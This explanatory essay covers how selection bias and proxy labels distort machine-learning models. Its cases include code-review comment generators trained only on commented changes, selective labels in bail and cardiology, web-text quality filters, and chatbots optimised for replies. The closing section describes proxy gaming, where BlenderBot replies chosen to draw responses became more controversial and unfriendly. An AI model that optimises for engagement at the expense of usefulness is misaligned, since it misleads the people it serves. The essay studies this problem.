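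*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system that scores its own actions before carrying out only the promising ones. If it wrongly gives an action a low score, it never tries the action and so gets no evidence that the score was wrong. In code review, a company might let an AI reviewer decide which changes need a human reader. If the tool approves all changes to configuration files without sending them to a person, nobody will comment on them, and a later version trained on human comments will have no examples that teach it to flag them.

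Experts can leave the same kind of gap when they all decide a type of case the same way. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, for example, there is no record of how such defendants behave on bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail in this situation, even when the model has all the information the experts had.

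### An answer that never appears in the data

A comment writer has to predict what a good reviewer would do with a change, and one of the options is to write nothing. Its task has two parts:

P(this comment | X) = P(any comment | X) × P(this comment | X, some comment)

The first factor is whether a reviewer comments on a change, and the second is what they write, given that they comment. Training on commented changes teaches a model only the second. Every change in the training data has a comment, so the model learns to always comment.

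In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, reviewers commented on 250. A model that had learned perfectly from those 250 would comment on all 1,000, including 630 sound changes that the reviewers had not commented on. On each of these, it would produce the comment a reviewer would most plausibly have written if they had found something to say, such as a request for a clearer name or a warning about a fault that isn't there.

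Keeping only examples that received comments is an extreme form of selection that depends on the outcome. Examples without comments never pass the filter, so collecting more data the same way won't include them, and reweighting the remaining examples can't replace them.

The closest thing to silence in such data is a quick approval like "LGTM". A team that keeps only comments requesting a specific improvement, as Liu and colleagues did, also removes these approvals. This could make the model more likely to find fault with everything.

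A general-purpose language model was trained on plenty of other text, and its developers can instruct it to stay silent when it has nothing useful to add. But further training on changes that received comments gives it no examples of staying silent, and may well make it less likely to do so.

Text for training chatbots can have the same gap. Suppose a developer collects questions and answers from a forum and discards the questions nobody answered. Many of those were probably too vague to answer, or nobody knew the answer. The training data will then contain thousands of confident answers but very few cases where the best reply was to ask for more details or admit ignorance.

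### When the filter changes the prevalence

Another kind of filter passes both faulty and sound changes, but in the wrong proportions. Consider a classifier with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which means that it flags 70% of faulty changes and correctly leaves 70% of sound ones alone. (Sensitivity is another name for recall.) The table shows what happens if it keeps these rates while prevalence varies across three sets of 1,000 changes:

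| Prevalence of faults | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 70% |
| 25% | 175 of 250 | 225 of 750 | 44% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 21% |

As in the first precision example, the rows differ only in prevalence. A team that tested the classifier on an even split would expect seven in ten flags to be right, but at 10% prevalence its programmers would find that only about two in ten were.

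On evenly split data, CodeReviewer predicted comments with a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 65.6%, which implies that it flagged about 18% of uncommented hunks. With three uncommented hunks for every commented one, its precision would be 55%. If only 10% of hunks received comments, as Hellendoorn and colleagues found in the projects they studied, it would be 29%. None of these figures measures how well the model predicts faults.

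A wrong prevalence also distorts the probabilities that a model reports. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula for correcting them. If p is the model's probability of a fault, t is the prevalence in the training data and d is the prevalence where the model is deployed, then

corrected probability = (d/t) × p / [(d/t) × p + ((1 − d)/(1 − t)) × (1 − p)].

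Suppose a model trained on an even split gives a change a 90% chance of being faulty, on a project where 10% of changes have faults. Then d/t is 0.2 and (1 − d)/(1 − t) is 1.8, so the corrected probability is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 50%.

The ratio r(X) gives the same answer. A team would get an even split from this project by keeping every faulty change and one in nine of the sound ones, so r(X) is 9. The model's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and dividing those odds by 9 gives even odds.

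The correction never affects the order in which a model ranks changes, so a team that always inspects the 20 riskiest doesn't need it, but a team that flags every change above a fixed cut-off does. To flag changes that are more likely than not to be faulty, that team would need to raise the cut-off on the model's original scale from 50% to 90%.

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data split evenly between two classes, then tested them on data where one class made up only 10% of the cases. Accuracy was 90.1% without correcting for the new prevalence, 94.0% with the correction, and 93.6% when they had to estimate the prevalence from the unlabelled test cases.

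The formula works only if the filter depends only on the label, so that the faulty changes in the training data are typical of all faulty changes, and likewise for the sound ones. Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent result under the same assumption in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and warned that discarding examples by a fixed rule can introduce bias if the rule is related to some property of the examples. Li and colleagues discarded uncommented hunks at random, which meets the condition for predicting comments. The reviewers' commenting does not meet it for predicting faults, because reviewers notice some faults much more readily than others.

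### How a filter creates false links

The most misleading filters depend on both the outcome and something else. Suppose that 30% of changes are faulty, that 30% are prominent, meaning they touch a file that many colleagues watch, and that the two are unrelated. A change receives a comment if it is faulty, prominent or both. An expert then checks every commented change, so each one is labeled correctly in the training data.

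Of 1,000 changes, 510 receive comments:

| | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prominent changes | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All other changes | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| Commented, prominent | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Commented, not prominent | 210 | 210 | 100% |

A change in an obscure file receives a comment only if something is wrong with it, while a change in a popular file receives one either way. Prominence therefore looks like strong evidence of sound code among the commented changes, even though it is unrelated to faults among all changes. A model trained on the commented changes will learn that obscure changes are always faulty, and on the full stream it will be wrong about 490 of the 700 obscure changes.

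The example is extreme, but a milder filter has a similar effect. If reviewers also commented on 10% of the obscure but sound changes, the commented data would contain 49 of them, and 81% of its obscure changes would be faulty.

Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that influenced selection doesn't help here, because it works only if those variables fully explain selection. The model already includes prominence, and prominence is the variable whose effect it gets wrong. If the team left prominence out, the model would give every change a 59% chance of being faulty (300 out of 510), about twice the true rate. Correcting for prevalence would fix that estimate, but it can't remove the false link from the model that includes prominence, because the filter distorts the odds by a different amount for each group.

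Economists came across the same problem in data on wages, which exist only for people who have a job. Suppose that women with little schooling tend to work only if they receive an unusually good offer. The women with little schooling who appear in the data will then earn more than such women typically could, and schooling will seem to matter less than it does. In symbols, if wages are βX + u, where X is schooling and u is everything unrecorded, then

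average wage given X and S = 1 = βX + average of u given X and S = 1.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that the bias is an ordinary omitted-variable error. A regression on the selected sample leaves out the last term, so the estimated effect of X wrongly includes the effect of that term. In Heckman's two-stage solution, an analyst first estimates each person's chance of being in the sample, then uses that estimate to calculate the missing term and adds it to the regression. Heckman tried the method on a model of female labour supply. Zadrozny points out that it applies only to linear regression.

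### A medical example

A recent study of heart patients suggests that this kind of filter can reverse a model's predictions. Doctors can fully confirm a blocked coronary artery only by catheterisation, which involves threading a thin tube to the heart, and they do this only for patients who worry them. A patient with a normal heart trace (ECG) usually has the procedure only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms. Among catheterised patients, a normal trace may therefore be associated with disease, much as obscure files were associated with faults.

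Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on the traces of catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. They measured each model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among patients whom doctors hadn't tested, they scored only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days, which means they tended to rank patients who had such an event below those who didn't.

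The comparison is inexact because it uses a different outcome for each group. Nobody knows which untested patients had a blocked artery, and a cardiac event can have other causes. For example, some frail patients may be poor candidates for a stent and also likely to die.

Researchers avoided this problem in a simulation, where they knew every probability. They made 70% of disease cases undetectable from the model's input, and gave doctors extra information about these cases. When testing was random, a model trained on tested patients ranked untested ones better than chance. As testing became more targeted, its AUROC fell below 0.5, eventually reaching 0.38. A model trained only on the detectable kind of disease stayed above 0.5. The reversal required both targeted testing and undetectable disease.

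The researchers also trained models on a separate group of patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone imaging of their coronary arteries. They then applied these to the same untested patients:

| Condition the model learned to predict | AUROC for a cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
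| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome (STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina) | 0.517 |

Among the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing. A simpler explanation for some of it may be that heart attack patients presumably counted as negative examples when the model learned to recognise unstable angina, which would teach it to give low scores to the most alarming traces. Selective testing also doesn't neatly explain the results for heart attacks without the characteristic pattern. These can leave the trace normal too, yet the model trained on them still performed well.

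In code review, a model that sees only a diff hunk can't detect a fault that depends on code elsewhere. If reviewers who know the whole project comment on many such faults, a model trained on the commented hunks may learn to treat harmless-looking code as suspicious.

### Why a test set with the same filter looks fine

If the examples that developers hold back for testing passed the same filter, the test compares the model with the same distorted probabilities that it learned. In the prominence example, suppose that the model flags every change that isn't prominent:

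| | Commented changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged | 210 of 510 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 100% | 30% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 42% |

The model looks excellent on the commented changes, but on all changes it finds 70% of the faults by flagging 70% of the code, which is no better than flagging changes at random. A team that treated every change as sound would be right 70% of the time. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 82% more precisely.

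A model that writes comments can pass its tests for a similar reason. If every test example has a human comment, the test measures how well the model words its comments but never penalizes it for commenting when it should have written nothing.

Zadrozny showed that testing on selected examples can misstate a model's accuracy even when selection depends only on the inputs, X, and the model has learned correctly. Suppose a model is right about 90% of routine changes and 60% of payment changes, and the project has equal numbers of both. Its true accuracy is 75%, but if nine in ten test examples are routine, its measured accuracy will be 87%. Zadrozny therefore argues that accounting for selection matters more when testing a model than when training it.

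Testing is even harder with selective labels, as in the bail example, where outcomes exist only for released defendants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

Their solution uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. An analyst takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the remaining defendants failed to appear in court with how often those released by the stricter judge did. This works because the algorithm chooses only among people whose outcomes are known. The method can't show how the algorithm would do if it released people whom even the most lenient judge had detained.

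In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes finding the same one-sided evidence while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company wanted to know whether a model could safely expand lending, which these missing cases would have shown.

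An analyst can still work out the best and worst cases. In the prominence example, the model flags 700 changes, of which 210 have comments and confirmed faults. The team has no information about the other 490, so the model's precision could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. D'Amour explains that the gap between such limits depends on how many cases the model would accept that the human decision-makers didn't.

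A team could narrow the range by assuming that selection depends only on X, but Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that nobody can test this assumption directly from the data. The commented changes would look the same even if all 490 uncommented ones were faulty. The team can partly test whether every kind of example has some chance of being selected, since a missing kind leaves a visible gap.

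Data can also have measurement error in addition to selection bias. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university that wants to admit students with high potential. The university sees grades only for the students it admitted, and discrimination may make those grades a biased measure of potential. Admitting applicants by lottery for a year would remove the selection bias, but not any bias in the grades.

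## What has happened when such models met unfiltered inputs?

Google and Atlassian have both described how tools trained on selected review comments performed on ordinary code changes. Neither company set out to measure the effect of the selection, so their figures could also have other causes.

### Google's AutoCommenter

AutoCommenter, the Google tool that flags departures from coding guidelines, learned from human review comments that linked to a guideline page. Vijayvergiya and colleagues extracted these comments from the company's review history and paired each with the file it referred to, which gave about 800,000 training examples. They trained the model to predict from the file where the comment was and which page it cited.

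A link to a rule is a good sign that a comment is correct, because a reviewer who looks up a rule has probably found a real violation. A missing link is much less informative, because reviewers often point out violations without citing the rule. The model could give an empty answer for a file with no violations, but it seems to have had little training in doing so. Every file in the dataset had at least one relevant comment (85% had one, 11% had two and 4% had three or more).

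Training like this should produce a model that comments on everything. To prevent this, the researchers had AutoCommenter post only predictions with a confidence score above a threshold. They began with a cautious 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they read several hundred results, about 80% of the predictions below the threshold were correct, so they gave each guideline page its own threshold. They set these thresholds using held-back examples that had passed the same filter, so they couldn't use those examples to measure how often the tool would comment on ordinary files.

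In a test on complete past reviews, with the results not posted, the model flagged violations in 6% of the changed files, but 80% of its comments were on lines the programmer hadn't touched.

A likely reason is that the model saw the text of a whole file, with nothing to show which lines were new. Human reviewers often focus on the new lines, so whether a line had changed affected which violations entered the training data. Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that influenced selection is meant to prevent this omission. Many of the comments on old lines may have been correct, since old code breaks guidelines too, but programmers rarely act on comments about code they haven't changed.

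The researchers solved the problem with a rule that removed all comments on unchanged lines, which reduced the share of changed files with a comment to 1.3%. They then had the model consider four candidate answers for each file instead of one, which raised the share to 3.9% and made the comments more varied. The ten most frequently cited pages accounted for 41% of comments, down from 80%. Nobody counted how many of the files contained a violation, so none of these percentages is an error rate.

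When about 3,000 volunteers started using the tool, many soon complained about its advice on Python imports. The guideline on imports had changed in early 2022, and the model had learned from comments that reviewers wrote before then. Those comments were correct at the time, so an expert checking them against the old rules would have found nothing wrong.

### Which comments Google suppressed

The 15 programmers who rated about 370 of AutoCommenter's comments found several kinds that were rarely useful. Some cited a page with so many guidelines that it was hard to tell which one applied. Others were recurring mistakes. For example, one guideline recommends the C++ function push_back over a similar one, emplace_back, when both would do the same job, but the model also recommended push_back where emplace_back was the right choice. Filtered training is a plausible cause, since reviewers don't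 cite a guideline when a programmer is right not to follow it.

Vijayvergiya and colleagues stopped the tool from citing 17 guideline pages that led to unhelpful comments. Without those comments, the share that users marked as useful would have risen from 54% to 66%, and the raters' figure from 60% to 74%. The researchers also suppressed five similar pages and rewrote the summaries of the most frequently cited ones. They then reached their 80% target for a wider launch.

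The 66% and 74% are probably too optimistic because the researchers calculated them from the same comments they used to choose the pages. If a page appeared only twice in the sample and happened to do badly both times, removing it would improve the figures even if its comments were usually good. The 80% is better evidence because it includes feedback on later comments, but it still depends on the small minority of users who click a button.

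Suppressing guideline pages makes a tool more precise but narrows what it can find. After the full launch, 85 pages accounted for 90% of AutoCommenter's comments. Human reviewers had cited those pages in only 35% of their comments that linked to a guideline.

Google also ran a randomised experiment in which about half of its programmers had access to AutoCommenter. This avoids judging the tool only by the comments that people responded to. The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time programmers spent on them or how many rounds of comments they needed, but they found a slight improvement in coding speed. A large effect on reviews would have been surprising because the tool commented on so few files.

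### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking software Jira, trained a model to choose among code review comments written by another model. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes comments on a pull request, and a second language model removes those that don't fit the code. A much smaller model, the comment ranker, then estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to a code change. Atlassian trained the ranker on over 50,000 of the tool's own earlier comments, each labeled by whether programmers had resolved it.

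In one week of July 2025, programmers resolved 38.7% of the tool's comments and 44.45% of those from human reviewers. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues define resolution as a change to the commented lines that also resolves the issue. But in a blog post about the ranker, Atlassian counts a comment as resolved after any later change to the commented line. Alenezi warns that such rates aren't evidence of repairs without further validation.

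The blog post also reports that the resolution rate fell from about 40% to about 33% when Atlassian extended the tool from a limited number of repositories to all of its internal ones. (A repository holds a project's code and history.) Atlassian then retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from all of these repositories, instead of the original 10,000 or so, and the rate returned to about 40%. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* doesn't mention the drop.

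Atlassian attributes the fall mainly to the first ranker's limited training data. This is plausible, because a model trained on a few projects may not predict well which comments programmers on other projects find useful. But the rate could have fallen even if the ranker worked as well as before. For example, a ranker might be twice as likely to pass a comment that programmers would act on as one they wouldn't. If they would act on 25% of all the comments the language model writes, they would resolve 40% of those the ranker passes. In repositories where they would act on only 20% of all comments, they would resolve 33% of those passed.

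Programmers in the new repositories may have acted on fewer comments for reasons unrelated to their code. The first teams to use the tool may have been more enthusiastic about it. Some projects also revise recent code more often than others, so more of their commented lines would change whether or not the comments were useful.

The recovery is stronger evidence for Atlassian's explanation, but it isn't conclusive either. Programmers may have become used to the tool during the same period. Atlassian also replaced the language model that wrote the comments, although it says the resolution rate stayed steady when it switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stricter cut-off would have raised the rate by reducing the number of comments posted, but Atlassian says coverage stayed similar. Even if retraining caused the recovery, the new dataset was both larger and more varied, and the figures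 don't show which change mattered.

The tool had more than 400 external customers in its trial phase, and Atlassian says their figures were better than those of its own staff. Their code presumably resembled the ranker's training data no more closely than Atlassian's other repositories did. But these customers had chosen to try the tool, so they may have been unusually willing to follow its advice.

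Atlassian could have distinguished between these explanations by randomly assigning pull requests in the new repositories to the old ranker, the new one or a third ranker trained on only 10,000 comments from all repositories. If the old ranker had also recovered to 40%, retraining couldn't have caused the recovery.

Retraining doesn't remove the selection bias in the ranker's data, because Atlassian still has no outcomes for the comments that the ranker rejects.

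Atlassian's estimate of the tool's benefits also depends on which pull requests the tool commented on. Requests that received a comment from the tool took a median of 14.35 hours to merge and had an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 20.73 hours and 4.45 comments for other requests in the same repositories. But the tool influenced which requests received its comments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared all pull requests before and after the wider launch, over 77 weeks, and again found significant reductions in both measures. This comparison doesn't depend on which requests received the tool's comments, but other changes at the company around that time could have contributed to the reductions.

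### Pull requests that needed no changes

None of these figures measures how often a model comments when it shouldn't. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half needed changes, and the rest were clean.

The researchers used a language model to identify the changes that reviewers had asked for, and two people checked each request. They also removed requests whose code had needed a later bug fix, where they could detect one, so that the clean group would contain few faults that reviewers had missed. Another language model then compared each tool's review with the list of necessary changes. A comment counted as correct if it matched a change on the list and as a false alarm otherwise.

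The tools included CodeReviewer, the model that Li and colleagues had trained only on commented changes. Llama-Reviewer is a larger model that also learned to comment on individual hunks. The other tools use general-purpose language models:

| Tool | Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms per request | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | Own | 4.2% | 11.4% | 2.4 | 10.25 |
| Llama-Reviewer | Own | 4.3% | 23.1% | 4.7 | 7.38 |
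| Hybrid-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 20.4% | 6.4 | 0.77 |
| LLM-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 21.3% | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| PR-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 23.2% | 1.1 | 0.40 |

CodeReviewer had the highest BLEU score, meaning its wording was closest to human reviewers', but only about one in 24 of its suggestions was correct. PR-Review had the highest precision in the table and the lowest BLEU score. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to style, because CodeReviewer writes short, informal remarks like those of human reviewers, while PR-Review writes long, structured reports. When three experts chose the better of two reviews for the same request, BLEU scores matched their choices less often than chance would predict. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and identified poorly matched measures of this kind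 as a weakness of the whole field.

CodeReviewer's results are what one would expect from a model trained only on commented changes, but filtered training can't be the only cause of false alarms. Hybrid-Review, which adds the output of conventional code-checking programs to a language model's instructions, was less precise than CodeReviewer even though its model wasn't trained only on commented changes. CodeReviewer was also at a disadvantage because it processed one hunk at a time, without the rest of the project.

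Instructions also affect false alarms. LLM-Review and PR-Review used the same model, but PR-Review's more careful instructions reduced false alarms by about half. A fair test of filtered training would train one copy of a model on commented changes and another on all changes, then give both the same instructions. The benchmark doesn't include such a comparison.

The published results also make it possible to work out how PR-Review behaved on each half of the benchmark when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro:

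| | Requests needing changes | Clean requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Suggestions | 672 | about 650 | about 1,320 |
| Correct suggestions | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Precision | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The tool made an average of 1.34 suggestions when a request needed changes and 1.30 when it didn't, so the number of comments was almost no help in telling which requests needed changes. A team that tested the tool only on requests needing changes would have measured a precision twice as high as on the full benchmark. If one in five requests needed changes and the tool behaved the same way, its precision would be about 7%.

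Some of these false alarms may have been good suggestions that no reviewer had thought of. To understand the rest, Zeng and colleagues read 100 of PR-Review's false alarms about how the code works. In 48, the tool had ignored relevant code elsewhere in the project. For example, it warned that a variable might have the wrong type when the same change guaranteed the right type. In another 17, it treated a large rewrite as suspicious in itself, and 16 were too vague to act on. More context could prevent many of these errors, whatever examples the model had learned from.

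GPT-5, the newest model in the published results, found more of the necessary changes than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both used PR-Review's instructions, with a recall of 36% compared with 23%. But its precision was slightly lower, at 15%, and it produced about two false alarms per request. Claude 4 Opus also had a precision of 15%. These models date from 2025 and are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models over-comment.

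Zeng and colleagues filtered the benchmark too, excluding every pull request that had received no review comments. Even the clean requests therefore include none that a reviewer approved without comment. They also chose clean requests similar in size to the others, so that a tool couldn't do well by flagging only large changes. This makes the test harder but less like the normal stream of requests. Tools might produce fewer false alarms on small, routine changes, or they might comment on those just as often.

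### Web pages that Reddit users liked

Developers of language models also use proxies to select training text, because they need far more text than people could read and judge. To train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Radford, Wu and colleagues collected millions of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three, based on users' votes. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, their paper on the model, calls this a "heuristic indicator" that people found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (reproduced in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*).

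These are very different reasons to like a page, and the votes don't show which ones people had. A page can also fail the test because nobody posted it on Reddit.

The resulting text was good enough to train a strong model for its time. On a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four systems its developers compared it with, without using the test's 127,000 training examples. This doesn't show how much the votes helped, because the comparison didn't include the same model trained on unselected pages.

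In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues used a public reconstruction of the data to study what this kind of selection lets through. They found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and that British and American news organisations were among the most common sources. Reddit's users also weren't typical of the public. In 2016, 71% were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

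### Web pages that resemble good writing

OpenAI also used resemblance to select web pages for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection of books, Wikipedia and the Reddit-selected pages from random web pages, then favoured pages that the classifier rated as likely to belong to the collection. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains that developers using this method have also kept some low-scoring pages to limit the effect of the classifier's biases. This gives unusual kinds of writing at least some chance of entering the training data.

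Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description. Their version correctly identified the source of about 92% of test documents. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools for which they could find school and neighbourhood information.

The classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. This alone doesn't prove the scores were unfair, because wealthier schools may produce better-edited newspapers. The effects of topic are harder to justify. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, after accounting for length and pronoun use. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, and doubling its length raised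 it by about 9.

The scores also didn't match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or whether a book had won literary awards. The schools weren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The researchers didn't train a language model on the selected text, so the study shows whose writing such a filter would remove but not how much worse a model would then handle that writing.

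Newer filters often select for educational value instead. A large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier, trained to predict those scores, rates the rest of the web using less compute. The classifier's score is a proxy for the language model's score, which is itself a proxy for how much a reader or a future model could learn from the page.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these scores depend on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average score from one widely used classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two other classifiers rose slightly more. At a common cut-off of 3, rewriting would let through 5% to 7% of the pages that had originally scored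 too low, depending on the classifier.

Part of this increase may be deserved. A clearer explanation of the same facts can be more educational, and the rewriting model may have removed clutter or added information despite its instructions. The researchers also asked people to score 100 pages, and these human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed the most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

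### Why filtering text still helps

Despite these problems, filtering usually produces better language models. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reaches this conclusion but cites a 2021 study by Gao in which very strict filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao attributed this to the filter's proxy for quality not representing those tasks well.

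In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) investigated why filtering works. They trained language models on web pages selected for their resemblance to various reference collections, and varied how many pages they kept. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with most of the collections, it eventually made the models worse at predicting text from the reference collection itself, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

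This seems odd if the filter finds pages that resemble the collection. The explanation lies in how the classifier calculates its score. For a page x, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and web pages gives

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) measure how common pages like x are in the reference collection and on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of both, while explanations of physics make up 2% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. Recipes then score 0.5 and physics scores 0.95. A strict filter will keep the physics and discard the recipes, although recipes are five times as common in the collection.

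The filter therefore selects pages unlike the rest of the web, much of which is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering improved predictions for the highest-scoring tenth of one reference collection but made them much worse for the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring tenth was also the most similar to the science questions, which explains how a model can improve on those questions while getting worse on the collection as a whole.

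In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to select the top 20% of web pages as a new reference collection, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this collection answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. A model trained on the 1% of web pages that a second filter ranked as most typical of the collection answered 53.8% correctly. Filtering again therefore worked better than training on the collection itself. But the collection was a broad selection of web pages, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages are better than the same amount of carefully edited writing.

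The researchers also tested whether training on pages the filter scored highly helps a model with low-scoring ones. For comparison, they damaged some text by shuffling its words. Models trained on mostly intact text generally predicted the more damaged text better than models trained on it did. Training on high-scoring pages gave no such general advantage on low-scoring ones, so a good result on science questions is weak evidence that a model will perform well on the kinds of writing the filter removed.

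## What happens when a system is optimised for replies or positive reactions?

Filtering examples out of a model's training data leaves the model unprepared for them. Optimising for a proxy can cause the same problem without a filter, because the system starts to produce unfamiliar examples. For instance, developers can optimise a chatbot for hearts by retraining it or choosing among its draft replies to raise the expected number of hearts. The resulting replies may be unlike any in the records that made hearts look like a good proxy.

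Optimising a system for replies or positive reactions is a case of Goodhart's law, which in its general form holds that a measure becomes less trustworthy when people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control.

One problem with optimising for a proxy is that the score exaggerates the improvement in quality, even if the relationship between the two stays the same. Suppose a reply's score is the sum of its quality and its charm, which are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a chatbot drafts 20 replies and sends the one with the highest score, that reply will have an average score of 2.64, of which only 1.32 is quality and the rest is charm. Choosing this way still helps, since a random draft has an average quality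 of 0.

Optimisation can also change the link between hearts and usefulness. Suppose a reply with w friendly phrases has a usefulness of 6w − w², and every extra phrase makes a heart more likely. In past replies with up to three phrases, usefulness climbs from 0 to 5, 8 and 9, so hearts are a good guide to usefulness. A chatbot optimised for hearts may use six phrases, which brings usefulness back to 0. More data on the old replies wouldn't have revealed this, because none of them had more than three phrases.

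### Choosing the replies that people answer

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several proxies on BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot that is tiny by current standards. The study used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023, and labelled each one by what the user did next. Under the simplest rule, a message counted as good if the user replied at all. Other rules required a reply of at least 5 or 20 words, or a reply of at least 5 words in which a classifier detected joy or a certain tone.

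For each rule, the researchers trained a model to predict the label from the conversation so far and BlenderBot's message. BlenderBot then generated 20 replies, and the model picked the one it scored highest. Five crowdworkers voted between this reply and BlenderBot's ordinary one. A language model checked 200 replies per rule for unwanted behaviour. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the share that the ordinary reply won.

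| What counted as a good message | Lead (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot, for comparison | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral reply, 5 or more words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reply, 5 or more words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
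| Joyful reply, 5 or more words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Crowdworkers did not judge BlenderBot to be any better when its messages were chosen because a model predicted that people would reply to them. The average score from this "replied" model rose from 0.957 to 0.999 out of 1, but the model was right about only 68% of examples in a held-back set where half had received a reply, so its near-perfect score is very weak evidence that people would reply.

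Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke users to reply. That seems likely, since people often reply because a remark annoyed them. The increase from 17% to 24.5% is only 15 replies in 200, so chance may account for some of it. The fall to 8.5% under the joy rule is harder to explain by chance.

The rule with the largest lead, replies of at least 20 words, also tied for the most unfriendly messages. A proxy can therefore improve replies on average while making some worse. Excluding replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere raised the lead for the 20-word rule to 15.9 points and the lead for joy to 16.8.

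The crowdworkers' votes aren't a perfect measure of quality either. Their instructions described a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, which probably helped the cheerful rules. The researchers also collected a second hundred comparisons only for rules that had done well on the first hundred, so the leads may be slightly too high. They didn't put the new versions online, so the study doesn't show whether real users would have replied more often. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that having fewer controversial messages could be a drawback if the chatbot avoids serious subjects such as social injustice.

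### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

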